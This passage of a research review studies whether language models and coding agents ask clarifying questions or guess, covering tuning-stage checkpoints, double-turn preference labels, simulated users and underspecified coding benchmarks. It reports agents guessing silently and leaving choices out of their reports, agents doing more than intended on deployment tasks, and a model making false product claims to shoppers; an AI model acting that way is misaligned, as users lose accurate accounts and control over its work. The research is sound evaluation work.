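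Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the checkpoints of Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built by tuning Meta's Llama 3.1. *Tulu 3* (2024) gives a public checkpoint for each stage. These are the average recalls over all the datasets:

| Stage | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 44% | 49% |
| After SFT | 43% | 57% |
| After DPO | 53% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 51% | 66% |

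Preference tuning raised abstention by ten percentage points at both sizes. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OLMo 3 Instruct 7B, which refused more often after DPO than after SFT. These increases suggest that preference tuning does not always push models toward a confident answer. Clarifying questions could still have become less frequent if admissions of ignorance and answers with caveats increased by more.

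### Underspecified questions

AbstentionBench separates questions with "underspecified intent", where the user's meaning is unclear, from questions with "underspecified context", where the question is clear but the accompanying information is incomplete. Given a question of the first kind, "when is the last time we missed the ncaa tournament?", Qwen 2.5 32B asked which team the user meant. On questions of the second kind, Tülu 3's recall dropped sharply during SFT and stayed below the base model's, while its recall on most other kinds of question improved through SFT and DPO.

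The drop fits the idea that example replies can teach a model to guess. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that Tülu's training data contained too few prompts with missing context, but they did not test this by adding such prompts. The comparison with a base model also has the weaknesses described above. Many of the questions in this group are poor tests of whether a model will ask for clarification. Some refer to a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and the natural reply is to point that out.

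Training on similar questions may explain why Tülu did better elsewhere. Its SFT data included part of CoCoNot, a collection of prompts that a model should not simply comply with. AbstentionBench uses another part of CoCoNot for testing. CoCoNot's underspecified questions came from SituatedQA, one of the three sources for AbstentionBench's "underspecified intent" group. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap with CoCoNot could affect the results for Tülu and OLMo.

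SFT can also make models ask more. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), two instruction-tuned models trained on examples of clarification became more than ten percentage points better at choosing between asking and answering. Their final answers improved much less, partly because a model can correctly decide to ask and then ask about the wrong thing. The effect of SFT on asking evidently depends on the training examples.

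### Models tuned for reasoning

Some models receive further training to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the chat models from which they were made:

| Model | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 71% | 75% |
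| s1.1 32B | 43% | 80% |

Abstention fell by an average of 24 percentage points while accuracy rose slightly. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason longer improved its accuracy on math and science questions but did not make it abstain more. On one set of math problems, it abstained less.

Ratings of single replies probably did not cause this drop. DeepSeek R1 Distill learned by imitating the output of a larger reasoning model, so this stage did not depend on raters preferring guesses to questions. A model trained on problems that always have an answer could learn to produce one every time. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers bias models toward definite replies, but they did not isolate this effect.

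The models often notice that something is wrong. Their reasoning expressed uncertainty more often than their final answers did. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models given incomplete questions often spotted the gap early, then kept revisiting the question and guessing what the user intended. Their responses were two to four times as long as those to complete questions. Like GPT-4.1, which didn't use what it knew about ambiguity, these models seem to struggle partly with acting on what they recognize. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the drop may not apply to current ones.

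### How far the drop generalizes

In two of the three families that Jung and colleagues tested, the finished chatbot asked fewer questions than the base model, counting a broad class of questions. Llama changed in the opposite direction, so the drop is not a general effect of tuning. These families also provide no good evidence that preference tuning causes the drop, because OLMo's had begun by the end of SFT and Qwen's could partly reflect the counting method.

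No published study seems to have measured how often OLMo 3 or Tülu 3 asks clarifying questions after each tuning stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public SFT and DPO checkpoints for both families and for four sizes of OLMo 2, including the 13B DPO version missing from Jung and colleagues' comparison. Researchers could give each checkpoint the same vague and complete requests and count only the questions it asks before answering. Including complete requests would show whether a model had become better at choosing when to ask or just asked more often.

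This test would still leave some uncertainty about causes, because each checkpoint inherits behavior from the one before. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addressed this problem for a different behavior by training models along five paths that varied whether DPO and reinforcement learning were included and in what order. The open families are also a weak test of human raters' influence. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), GPT-4o scored the replies used for OLMo 2's preference tuning, under a procedure adapted from Tülu 3, so a drop in clarifying questions after DPO would show the effect of training on GPT-4o's preferences.

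Current commercial models may follow another pattern. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tracked how models respond when a user adds "right?" to a question. The open families behaved like older models at every stage, while recent commercial models resisted the suggestion, perhaps because of a training step that the open recipes lack. If developers have added a similar step for clarification, it would not show up in the open checkpoints.

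## An experiment that rated answers after one more turn

Comparing checkpoints can show that a model changed during preference tuning, but not which feature of the ratings caused the change. Zhang, Knox and Choi changed the ratings and kept an ordinary training method, DPO. They used double-turn labels, meaning that a clarifying question is rated only after the user has answered it and seen the model's next reply.

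When Zhang and colleagues trained models that could either ask or answer, every model asked more often after preference tuning than before. Preference tuning can therefore raise the asking rate. They did not train matching models on single-turn labels, so the study does not show that those labels lower the rate.

### Making a double-turn label

In a poster about the study, Zhang and colleagues imagine three people who ask who the highest-paid football player is. Two mean soccer and one means American football. The model has four candidate replies:

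| First reply | People who prefer it on sight | People who end up with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Cristiano Ronaldo…" | 2 | 2 |
| "Joe Burrow…" | 1 | 1 |
| A question about which sport they mean | 0 | 3 |
| A question about which time period they mean | 0 | 2 |

With single-turn labels, each person picks the answer that fits their own reading, and the answer "Ronaldo" wins. With double-turn labels, each person first answers the model's question, and the model replies again. The winner is the initial reply that led the most people to the right answer, which here is the question about the sport.

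The tie rule matters for the question about the time period. All three people answer "currently", the model names Ronaldo, and two of them are satisfied, the same number as if it had named Ronaldo at once. Zhang and colleagues break ties in favor of the direct answer, so they rank it above this question. Double-turn labels can therefore teach a model to avoid useless questions as well as to ask useful ones.

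The middle column is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues did not show these replies to raters, and some people might prefer a good question even before seeing the answer it leads to.

### When the two kinds of label disagree

Suppose 100 people send the same request, 60 meaning one thing and 40 another. A direct answer that assumes the more common meaning is right for 60 of them. A clarifying question leads to the right answer for only 90% of each group, because some replies are unclear and the model sometimes makes a mistake. If single-turn raters choose the answer when it fits what they meant and the question when it doesn't, they will favor the answer by 60 to 40, even though the question leads to the right answer for 90 people rather than 60.

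If 95 people share a reading, the answer satisfies 95 and the question still satisfies only 90, so the answer wins under both schemes.

| People with the more common reading | Satisfied by the answer | Satisfied after the question | Single-turn winner | Double-turn winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 90 | Answer | Question |
| 80 | 80 | 90 | Answer | Question |
| 95 | 95 | 90 | Answer | Answer |

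In this example the two schemes disagree whenever the more common reading has between 50% and 90% of users. Zhang and Choi (2025), two of the same researchers, likewise argue in *Clarify When Necessary* that the decision to ask should depend on whether one reading is dominant, and also on how much the user values speed over care. The user's time affects double-turn labels only when there is a tie. A question that satisfied 91 of 100 people would beat an answer that satisfied 90, even though all 100 would have to write another message.

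The result also depends on how the labels are counted, which is easy to miss. In the 60/40 case, the 100 people divide as follows:

- 54 get the right answer either way.
- 36 get it only if the model asks.
- 6 get it only if the model answers at once.
- 4 never get it.

Zhang and colleagues count the people each reply satisfied, which gives 90 for the clarifying question and 60 for the direct answer. Ordinary preference data instead records which of two replies each rater prefers. The 54 people who would get the right answer either way might well prefer not to be asked. If they and the four who never get it choose the direct answer, it wins 64 to 36, even though everyone has seen the outcome. If those 58 people split evenly, the question wins 65 to 35. Rating replies after one more turn is therefore not always enough to make a question win. The result also depends on whether the label records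 each rater's favorite or the number of people satisfied.

### Simulated users

Zhang and colleagues built the labels from NQ-Open without asking people to rate any replies. NQ-Open is a set of questions that people typed into Google, each with short answers from up to five annotators. For every different answer to a question, the researchers created one simulated user who wanted that answer.

The process had four steps:

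1. The model wrote six clarifying questions about a request. In the version where it could also answer directly, a direct answer joined the candidates.
2. A second model played each user. It saw the request, the clarifying question and the answer this user wanted, and wrote the user's reply.
3. A third model read the exchange and gave a final answer.
4. A program checked whether the final answer exactly matched the one the user wanted. The share of users with a match became the candidate's score.

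DPO then trained the model on pairs of candidates with different ranks. For the final test, GPT-4 replaced the simulated user from training, so that a model could not score well just by exploiting that simulated user's quirks.

The experiment simulates one user for each answer, which treats all readings as equally common. If NQ-Open lists both Ronaldo and Burrow, half of the simulated users want Burrow, no matter how few real people do. A request that real users would split 95/5 is therefore treated as a 50/50 split, and training on the resulting labels could lead a model to ask about readings that hardly anyone has in mind.

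This distortion affects a minority of the training requests, because only about 10% of NQ-Open's training questions have more than one recorded answer. The rest have a single simulated user, so a clarifying question can beat a direct answer only if the direct answer was wrong and the clarifying question led to the right one. Most of the labels therefore measured whether another exchange helped the model find the one recorded answer, not whether a clarifying question separated two readings.

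### Models that always ask

Zhang and colleagues started with the base models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They used SFT to train each model to imitate 8,000 clarifying questions written by GPT-4. They then tuned copies of each model with DPO, using different ways to rank the six candidate questions. In every case, the same kind of separate model gave the final answers, so differences in the results should come from the questions.

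The test used 1,960 questions from AmbigQA. Of these, 1,172 are ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each, and 788 have one answer. The score is F1, which here combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of expected answers it finds. When the model asks a clarifying question, an answer counts only if it goes to the simulated user who wanted it.

| Base model | Direct answer | Asks, after SFT | Asks, after DPO with a single-turn reward model | Asks, after DPO with double-turn labels |
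|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels gave the best result for all three models, 4.4 to 5.6 points above the single-turn reward model. Direct answers scored low partly because of how they were measured. A model that gives one correct answer to a question with four expected answers scores only 40. However, when Zhang and colleagues let the direct-answer models give as many answers as were expected, the models' overall scores changed by less than half a point.

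These figures are the best-known evidence against single-turn labels, but they measure the quality of questions. Every model in the last three columns always asks a question. The single-turn reward model ranked clarifying questions only against one another, never against a direct answer, so it could not discourage asking. Adding the direct answer to the ranked list would have let Zhang and colleagues test whether single-turn labels discourage asking.

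The reward model also does not represent human raters. Its developers, Zhu, Frick and colleagues, trained it on Nectar, which *Starling-LM-7B-alpha* describes as a "GPT-4 labeled ranking dataset". Nectar contains 183,000 prompts with seven replies each, or 3.8 million comparisons, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. The developers acknowledge in the model's documentation, berkeley-nest's *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, that it probably shares GPT-4's preferences, including one for longer replies. It could therefore rank a longer question first even if another of the six is more useful.

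The two ranking methods differ in more than timing. The double-turn method is given the answer each user wants and scores questions by nearly the same standard as the final test, while the reward model has neither advantage. A fairer comparison would use a judge who knows what the user wants but has to rate the question before seeing the user's reply.

Looking one turn ahead does not guarantee a better result. A third method ranked questions by how probable the expected answers became after the user's reply. It scored higher than the single-turn reward model with Llama 3 (35.9) and Gemma (31.5), but lower with Llama 2 (27.2).

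The single-turn reward model did improve on SFT for the ambiguous questions, raising the score from 21.6 to 25.7 for Llama 2, from 26.5 to 26.7 for Llama 3 and from 23.6 to 25.7 for Gemma. With Llama 3, its overall score fell below SFT's because of the questions that have only one answer.

### Hints in the users' replies

Clarifying questions helped about as much on clear questions as on ambiguous ones. On clear questions, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 with double-turn training. On ambiguous questions, its score rose from 16.8 to 28.2. The similar gains are odd because a clear question has only one expected answer, so there are no competing readings for a clarifying question to separate.

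Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general. Their examples suggest another reason, which is that the simulated user knows the answer and can give part of it away:

- Asked when the film *Sea of Monsters* came out, the model asked whether the user meant the one released in 2013 or in 2022. The user chose 2013, and the model answered August 7, 2013. Without the exchange, it had answered March 26, 2010.
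- Asked how many islands the Federated States of Micronesia includes, the model asked which islands the user meant. The user replied that they meant all the islands and islets in the country. The model changed its answer from 600 to "607 islands and islet", which matched the recorded answer word for word.

A real person who asks when a film came out usually can't supply the year. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the whole expected answer, but replies that included a year or a revealing word could remain.

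Hints could also account for part of the advantage of double-turn labels. Those labels reward whichever question leads to the right answer, including one that draws out a hint. The advantage over the single-turn reward model was larger on clear questions for every base model:

| Base model | Advantage on ambiguous questions | Advantage on clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
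| Gemma | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Some of the "clear" questions may have readings that AmbigQA's annotators missed, and an extra exchange might help a model recall a fact without any hint. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The gains on ambiguous questions are the better estimate of what double-turn labels contribute to clarification, though hints could inflate those too.

### Models free to choose

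The most important result for the hypothesis comes from models that could either ask a clarifying question or answer directly. Zhang and colleagues first trained these models by SFT on a mixture of both, then by DPO with double-turn labels that compared six clarifying questions with one direct answer to the same request.

The study reports the average number of turns the model takes, counting 1 when it answers at once and 2 when it asks first. The asking rate is therefore that average minus 1.

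| Base model | Average turns, SFT | Average turns, DPO | Asking rate, SFT | Asking rate, DPO | F1, SFT | F1, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.12 | 1.56 | 12% | 56% | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 | 1.40 | 1.57 | 40% | 57% | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| Gemma | 1.43 | 1.61 | 43% | 61% | 20.3 | 24.6 |

The asking rate rose in all three models, and in Llama 2 it more than quadrupled, so preference tuning does not always suppress questions. Whether it raises or lowers the asking rate depends on which replies are labeled as better, as the formula for ideal training predicts.

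These models had also learned to ask clarifying questions during SFT, which made the increase easier to achieve. A chatbot that almost never asks them would produce few to compare.

The models were only slightly better than chance at telling which questions were ambiguous. Llama 2's choice to ask or answer agreed with AmbigQA's labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random while asking equally often. The results for Llama 3 (54.0% against 51.1%) and Gemma (54.3% against 52.1%) were similar. A separate model trained to recognize ambiguous questions reached 59.0% with Llama 2.

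The models did better on a second measure, which treats answering at once as correct only if the user's question is clear and the model's answer is right. Llama 2 scored 61.9% on this measure, compared with 55.4% for random choice. This suggests that the models had learned something about when their answers were reliable. The labels would encourage this, since for most training requests they could favor a clarifying question only when the direct answer was wrong.

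Some of the additional questions may be requests for facts the model lacks, rather than for clarification of what the user means. Such requests would be pointless in ordinary use, because the user doesn't know the facts either.

The size of the increase is therefore a poor guide to current chatbots. These base models were often wrong even on clear questions, so a direct answer was easy to beat. A stronger model's direct answers would be correct more often and would win more of the ties. Training it on the same labels could then raise its asking rate by less, or lower it.

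Two other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. The answers were a few words long, so the models could not state an assumption or cover several readings. The main results also came from using separate models to ask and to answer, whereas a chatbot does both. When Zhang and colleagues merged the two models in the system that always asked before answering, the score fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points, depending on the base model.

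### Tests with people and longer tasks

No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with human raters. The closest test with real users comes from Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed one to 15 details, and trained Qwen3-8B to ask a simulated user about what was missing. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the model's final description.

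When the model could ask one question per missing detail, it recovered 78.2% of those details after training, up from 27.7%. When it had to write the description without asking questions, it recovered 13.6% after training and 14.8% before. The improvement therefore came from the questions, not from better guessing.

The researchers then had 76 people describe a picture to the model, which asked questions until they chose to stop. A program generated an image from the result. Over 456 rounds, people using the trained model answered fewer questions and got descriptions and images closer to the original:

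| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per round | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Average length of a round | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |

The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, so people had more to read. Even so, training with a simulated user produced questions that worked better for real people, which resolves one doubt about Zhang and colleagues' method. Hints are also less of a concern here, because the participants could see the picture and could be expected to know the details.

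The study with people did not test the decision to ask, since both models asked at every turn. The simulations give some indirect evidence about it. Training always used a fixed number of questions and never rewarded the choice to ask. But when Pranav M R and colleagues let the models decide when to stop, the trained model asked more than the original, which rarely asked. It still stopped too early and missed details that more questions would have uncovered. The comparison did not include a version trained on single-turn labels.

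*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding questions that drew new information from the user. Human annotators favored its clarifying questions and the outlines it wrote afterward, which is also evidence about the quality of questions.

### Changing how far ahead the reward looks

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested the cause more closely by keeping the reward's measures the same and changing only when they were applied. They used Llama 3.1 8B on a document-editing task, with a reward that combined task success, brevity and engagement. One version scored only the model's next reply, while others applied the same measures after one, two or three further turns with a simulated user. Including the further turns led to documents closer to the target, less text to read and higher scores for interactivity.

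This is better evidence about timing than the comparison with the Starling reward model, but Wu and colleagues do not report how often each version asked clarifying questions. The interactivity score is a poor substitute, because the AI judge is instructed to give high scores for relevant questions of any kind.

One of the paper's examples compares a clarifying question with a direct answer. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The first reply supplies code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested, while the second asks about the user's preferences before writing anything. An AI judge rated the first reply more helpful, but the rewards that looked ahead strongly favored the second. The judge was instructed to assess whether a reply contains enough information to help the user, a standard that a clarifying question can hardly meet.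 The example shows how a single-turn rating can go wrong, but it is only one selected pair, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

Wu and colleagues also took a model trained on a coding task and tested it on questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model, and on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. The gap between the two rates widened from about 7 to 25 percentage points, so the model had become more selective as well as more inclined to ask.

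But Wu and colleagues did not run this test on a model trained with immediate rewards, so the increase can't be credited to looking ahead. They also list a system prompt that tells the assistant always to ask when a message is unclear. If only the trained model received it, the prompt could explain part of the difference. Their study with 201 people likewise compared the trained model only with the original and a prompted version, not with one trained on immediate rewards.

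*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of feedback directly, but it studied false claims instead of clarifying questions. A chatbot advised shoppers who could not see all of a product's features. An AI playing the shopper rated the advice either immediately or after learning more about how the purchase turned out. The researchers trained one model on each set of ratings and tested both models with 200 people.

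| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two models apart by their first impressions. In one example, the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper required, when neither did. A confident guess about an ambiguous request could also benefit from early ratings, since it looks helpful until the user discovers that it answered a different question. Liang and colleagues did not test this, but their design would suit it well. Researchers could train one model on ratings given before the user replies and another on ratings given afterward, then count how often each asks a clarifying question.

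## Coding agents given incomplete tasks

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and tests its own changes, often for dozens of steps without a person checking. The available studies suggest that coding agents, like chat models, guess by default, but that instructions can make them ask much more often. In one study, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked questions on about 19% of underspecified tasks when its instructions merely allowed questions. It asked on about 91% when the instructions told it to first make sure it had all the information it needed.

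### Why a wrong guess costs more

In a chat, a wrong guess usually wastes one reply. A coding agent may base many later changes on a wrong guess, and the user then has to undo them all. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library. The feature needs a newer version of another package than the library requires, and the request did not say whether to raise that requirement, warn users or let older installations go without Brotli. The agent in effect chose the last option and did not explain this in its report. Fang and colleagues imagine a user running into the problem three weeks later, when other code may already depend on the agent's choice.

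Tests often fail to reveal that an agent guessed at a missing requirement. *The tests passed the patch still guessed* describes a small experiment in which a feature request left open whether a change should be local or shared. The agent asked in five of nine runs. In the other four it changed the code without asking, and all four changes passed every test.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how unnoticed mistakes add up. They gave ten current agents chains of 20 requests, each starting from the code left by the previous one. The agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. Requests failed about twice as often when they started from broken code as when they started from working code. Cuadron and Gupta had checked that the requests could be solved as written, so the mistakes were mostly not misreadings of a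 vague task. But a wrong assumption is probably at least as hard for an agent to notice, because the code does what the agent intended.

Software tasks often leave several details unspecified. An agent that guesses each of five independent details correctly 90% of the time gets all five right only 59% of the time.

Mistakes by coding agents have worse consequences, so asking can be worthwhile even when a guess is probably right. If a question takes the user a minute to answer and a wrong guess wastes half an hour, asking saves time on average unless the guess is more than about 97% likely to be right. However, people often leave agents to work alone, and a question can then hold up the work for hours. This favors asking at the start, or continuing with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

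By the same reasoning, an agent should ask more readily when a mistake could do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 69 kinds of software deployment and operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. The requests varied in how clearly they stated the action and its target, and in whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. Signs of wider damage barely reduced the agents' tendency to act. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the user intended in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Ji and colleagues had turned off the prompts for users to approve each action, but the agents could still have replied with a question.

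### Removing details from real software issues

Coding benchmarks typically give agents complete requirements at the start, as Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues note in *SWE-INTERACT*, so researchers who study clarification have to make tasks incomplete themselves. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects. Human annotators had judged that each issue contained enough information to solve it. GPT-4o then rewrote every issue as a summary that kept the technical terms but left out most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages.

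The researchers compared six models in three settings:

| Setting | What the agent receives | Questions to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Complete issue | Not possible |
| Hidden | Summary | Not possible |
| Interaction | Summary | Required |

GPT-4o also simulated the user. It was given the complete issue and told which files needed changing. It answered only from the issue text, and if a detail was missing, it replied that it did not have the information.

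Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that the agents almost never asked clarifying questions without explicit prompting, even when an issue lacked a great deal of information. This is the study's main claim about default behavior, but they give no asking rate and instead point to the Hidden setting, which did not allow questions. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it is for chat models, where researchers have measured near-zero asking rates.

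### Asking when it is optional

A separate test let the agents decide whether to ask questions. Each agent received either the complete issue or the summary, along with one of three instructions. The neutral instruction said the agent could ask if anything was unclear. The moderate one told it to check carefully that it had all the necessary information and to proceed only when everything was clear. The strong one said that asking questions was critical to success.

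This table shows asking rates calculated from the study's error rates. The first figure in each pair is for summaries and the second is for complete issues.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
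| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, choosing correctly between asking and proceeding 89% of the time when given strong encouragement to ask (chance is 50%). Sonnet 3.5 reached 84% with moderate encouragement, and stronger wording only added needless questions. No other model got above 69% with any wording. Llama asked about complete issues as often as incomplete ones, so encouragement made it ask more without making it more selective. DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the encouragement grew, and the researchers do not explain why.

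Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions when the instructions invited them but left them optional. When the instructions required questions, it asked about six per issue, more than any other model, so it was able to write them.

The summaries in this test are much shorter than the complete issues and lack their code and error messages, so a model could tell them apart by appearance without working out what was missing. This may make the Claude Sonnet models look better than they are, and it makes the other models' failures more striking. The test also counted questions only in an agent's first three turns. In the setting that required questions, the Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and then ask only about what they could not find. An agent that did this when questions were optional might count as not asking, so the table could understate how often such models ask.

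### What the answers were worth

All six models solved significantly more of the summarized issues when they had to ask questions than when they could not. The largest relative gain was 74%, which would raise a model's success rate from 20% to about 35%. With answers from the user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete issues, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%.

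The agents had to ask questions, so these gains show the value of the missing information, not the agents' ability to decide when they need it. Asking also didn't reduce the number of steps. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps with questions and 65 without, while Qwen 3 Coder averaged about 65 in both cases.

Some of the gains may be inflated because the simulated user knew which files to change, and people who report bugs often don't. DeepSeek-V2 asked for file locations on 31% of issues. On the rest, it did worse than when it couldn't ask questions at all. Claude Sonnet 4 asked for locations on 12% of issues and solved 61% of the others, so most of its gain must have come from learning what the user wanted.

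Asking more questions did not reliably bring better results. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, yet they obtained similar amounts of information by one of the study's measures. Some of DeepSeek-V2's questions were about details of the code that a user would be unlikely to know. Llama asked the fewest questions, and these were often too general to help, such as whether any workarounds existed.

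### A second agent that looks for gaps

An agent may overlook what a task leaves out while it is editing code, so Edwards and Schuster (2026) divided the work between two agents in *Ask or Assume?*. One edits the code, and the other reads the record of the work so far and looks for missing information. Edwards and Schuster tested this system on an underspecified version of the same 500 issues. The table shows the share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved in each setup.

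| Setup | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Incomplete issue, no questions | 54.8% |
| Incomplete issue, one agent prompted at every turn to check for gaps | 61.2% |
| Incomplete issue, separate agent looking for gaps | 69.4% |
| Incomplete issue, one agent told that it is incomplete and required to ask | 70.4% |
| Complete issue | 70.8% |

The two-agent system nearly matched the result for complete issues. A single agent did slightly better when Edwards and Schuster told it that the issue was incomplete and that it had to ask before doing anything else. But a real user who has forgotten a detail could not give this warning, and the two-agent system works without it.

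*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article that summarizes the study, gives the asking rates. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two-agent system asked on 68.8% of issues, with an average of 3.06 questions on each of those. The percentages in the article correspond to these counts:

| | Issues | Solved without questions | Solved by the two-agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System asked | 344 | 153 | 227 |
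| System did not ask | 156 | 121 | 120 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from issues on which the system asked questions. The agent could solve most of the others anyway, which supports Edwards and Schuster's view that the system chose well when to ask. But all 500 issues lacked information, so the experiment can't show how often the system would bother a user whose request was complete.

With Kimi K2.6, an open model, the same system asked questions on 87% of issues, averaging 8.71 per task. It also solved 69.4% overall, so the extra questions brought no visible benefit, although the two models may differ in other ways.

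The setups also differed in when they asked questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as a single agent that checked for gaps, it asked 43.9% of its questions late in the task, probably after doing much of the work. The two-agent system asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages. A count limited to the first few turns, like the one in *Ambig-SWE*, would miss many late questions. Late questions are also less useful, because the agent may already have built on a guess.

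### Newer models told to ask

Several studies of newer models instruct agents to ask questions, so their results do not show what agents do by default. They can still show whether an agent asks good questions when told it may.

For *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), Fang, Li and colleagues deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems and recorded the questions that would recover them. Models are instructed to ask one question if they find an ambiguity and otherwise to write the program. When the *CONTRA* study used these instructions with a limit of five questions per problem, GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the recorded questions, Grok 4.5 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. Most of GPT-5.5's questions were relevant (59% matched a real gap), but it asked too few. Longer reasoning helped models write correct programs but barely improved their ability to find ambiguities.

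Models could still write a correct program after failing to ask a question. Fang and colleagues developed a method that proposes questions, writes programs based on different answers, and keeps only questions whose answers change what the programs do. It raised the share of recorded questions that GPT-5.5 asked from 15% to 37%, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. The model may have guessed many details correctly, or made other mistakes that the answers could not prevent.

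*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on 100 larger projects based on paid jobs from the freelancing site Upwork. Each agent first questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help. The instructions required it to clarify important details. GPT-6 Astra did best, with software that passed every test on 67% of projects, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63%.

*SWE-Clar* also has a clarification score, which measures how well an agent understands the requirements after talking with the client, not how often it asks questions. A copy of the agent answers questions about the requirements, and another model grades the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%. Across the nine models, those with higher clarification scores tended to deliver more working projects (a correlation of 0.89). Understanding the client may lead to better software, or more capable models may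 be better at both.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven coding models and agents on programming problems with a missing goal, a missing constraint or a vague term. It describes the expected first response as "containing clarification questions", so this benchmark also assumes the agent will ask. GPT-5-Coder's first responses covered 87% of the main points that needed clarifying. In longer conversations, it needed an average of 1.5 turns to obtain a missing constraint, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

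### The same model in different software

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. Fang and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands, on the problems from *ClarifyCodeBench*. The model asked 6.3% of the recorded questions in Claude Code and 8.4% in OpenHands, but it asked a question on 5% of complete problems in Claude Code and 32.5% in OpenHands.

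The harness therefore had a large effect on needless questions and a small effect on useful ones. The comparison included only 80 complete problems, and the agent asked a question on about four of them in Claude Code and 26 in OpenHands. Claude Code is also designed for Anthropic's own models, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it asks when running Claude.

An agent that does not ask can still report what it assumed, as a chat model can. Fang and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Code, this time running Claude Opus 5, 40 small changes to make in open-source projects and asking it to explain each one briefly. The explanations gave users little warning that the agent had guessed. Of the 70 decisions mentioned, only 4.3% came with a statement of what the request had left unspecified, and 7.1% with another way to read the request. Half of the requests were complete, so some decisions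 may have needed no such explanation.

### Claude Code in ordinary use

At least one widely used coding agent does stop to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A blog post about the study by the software company Cosmic reports that, on the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

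The 16.4% is higher than most of the asking rates for chat models, but the two are not directly comparable. Anthropic counted all turns, whether or not the request was ambiguous. It also counted many kinds of stop. When Claude sorted the reasons for which it had stopped, these were the most common:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
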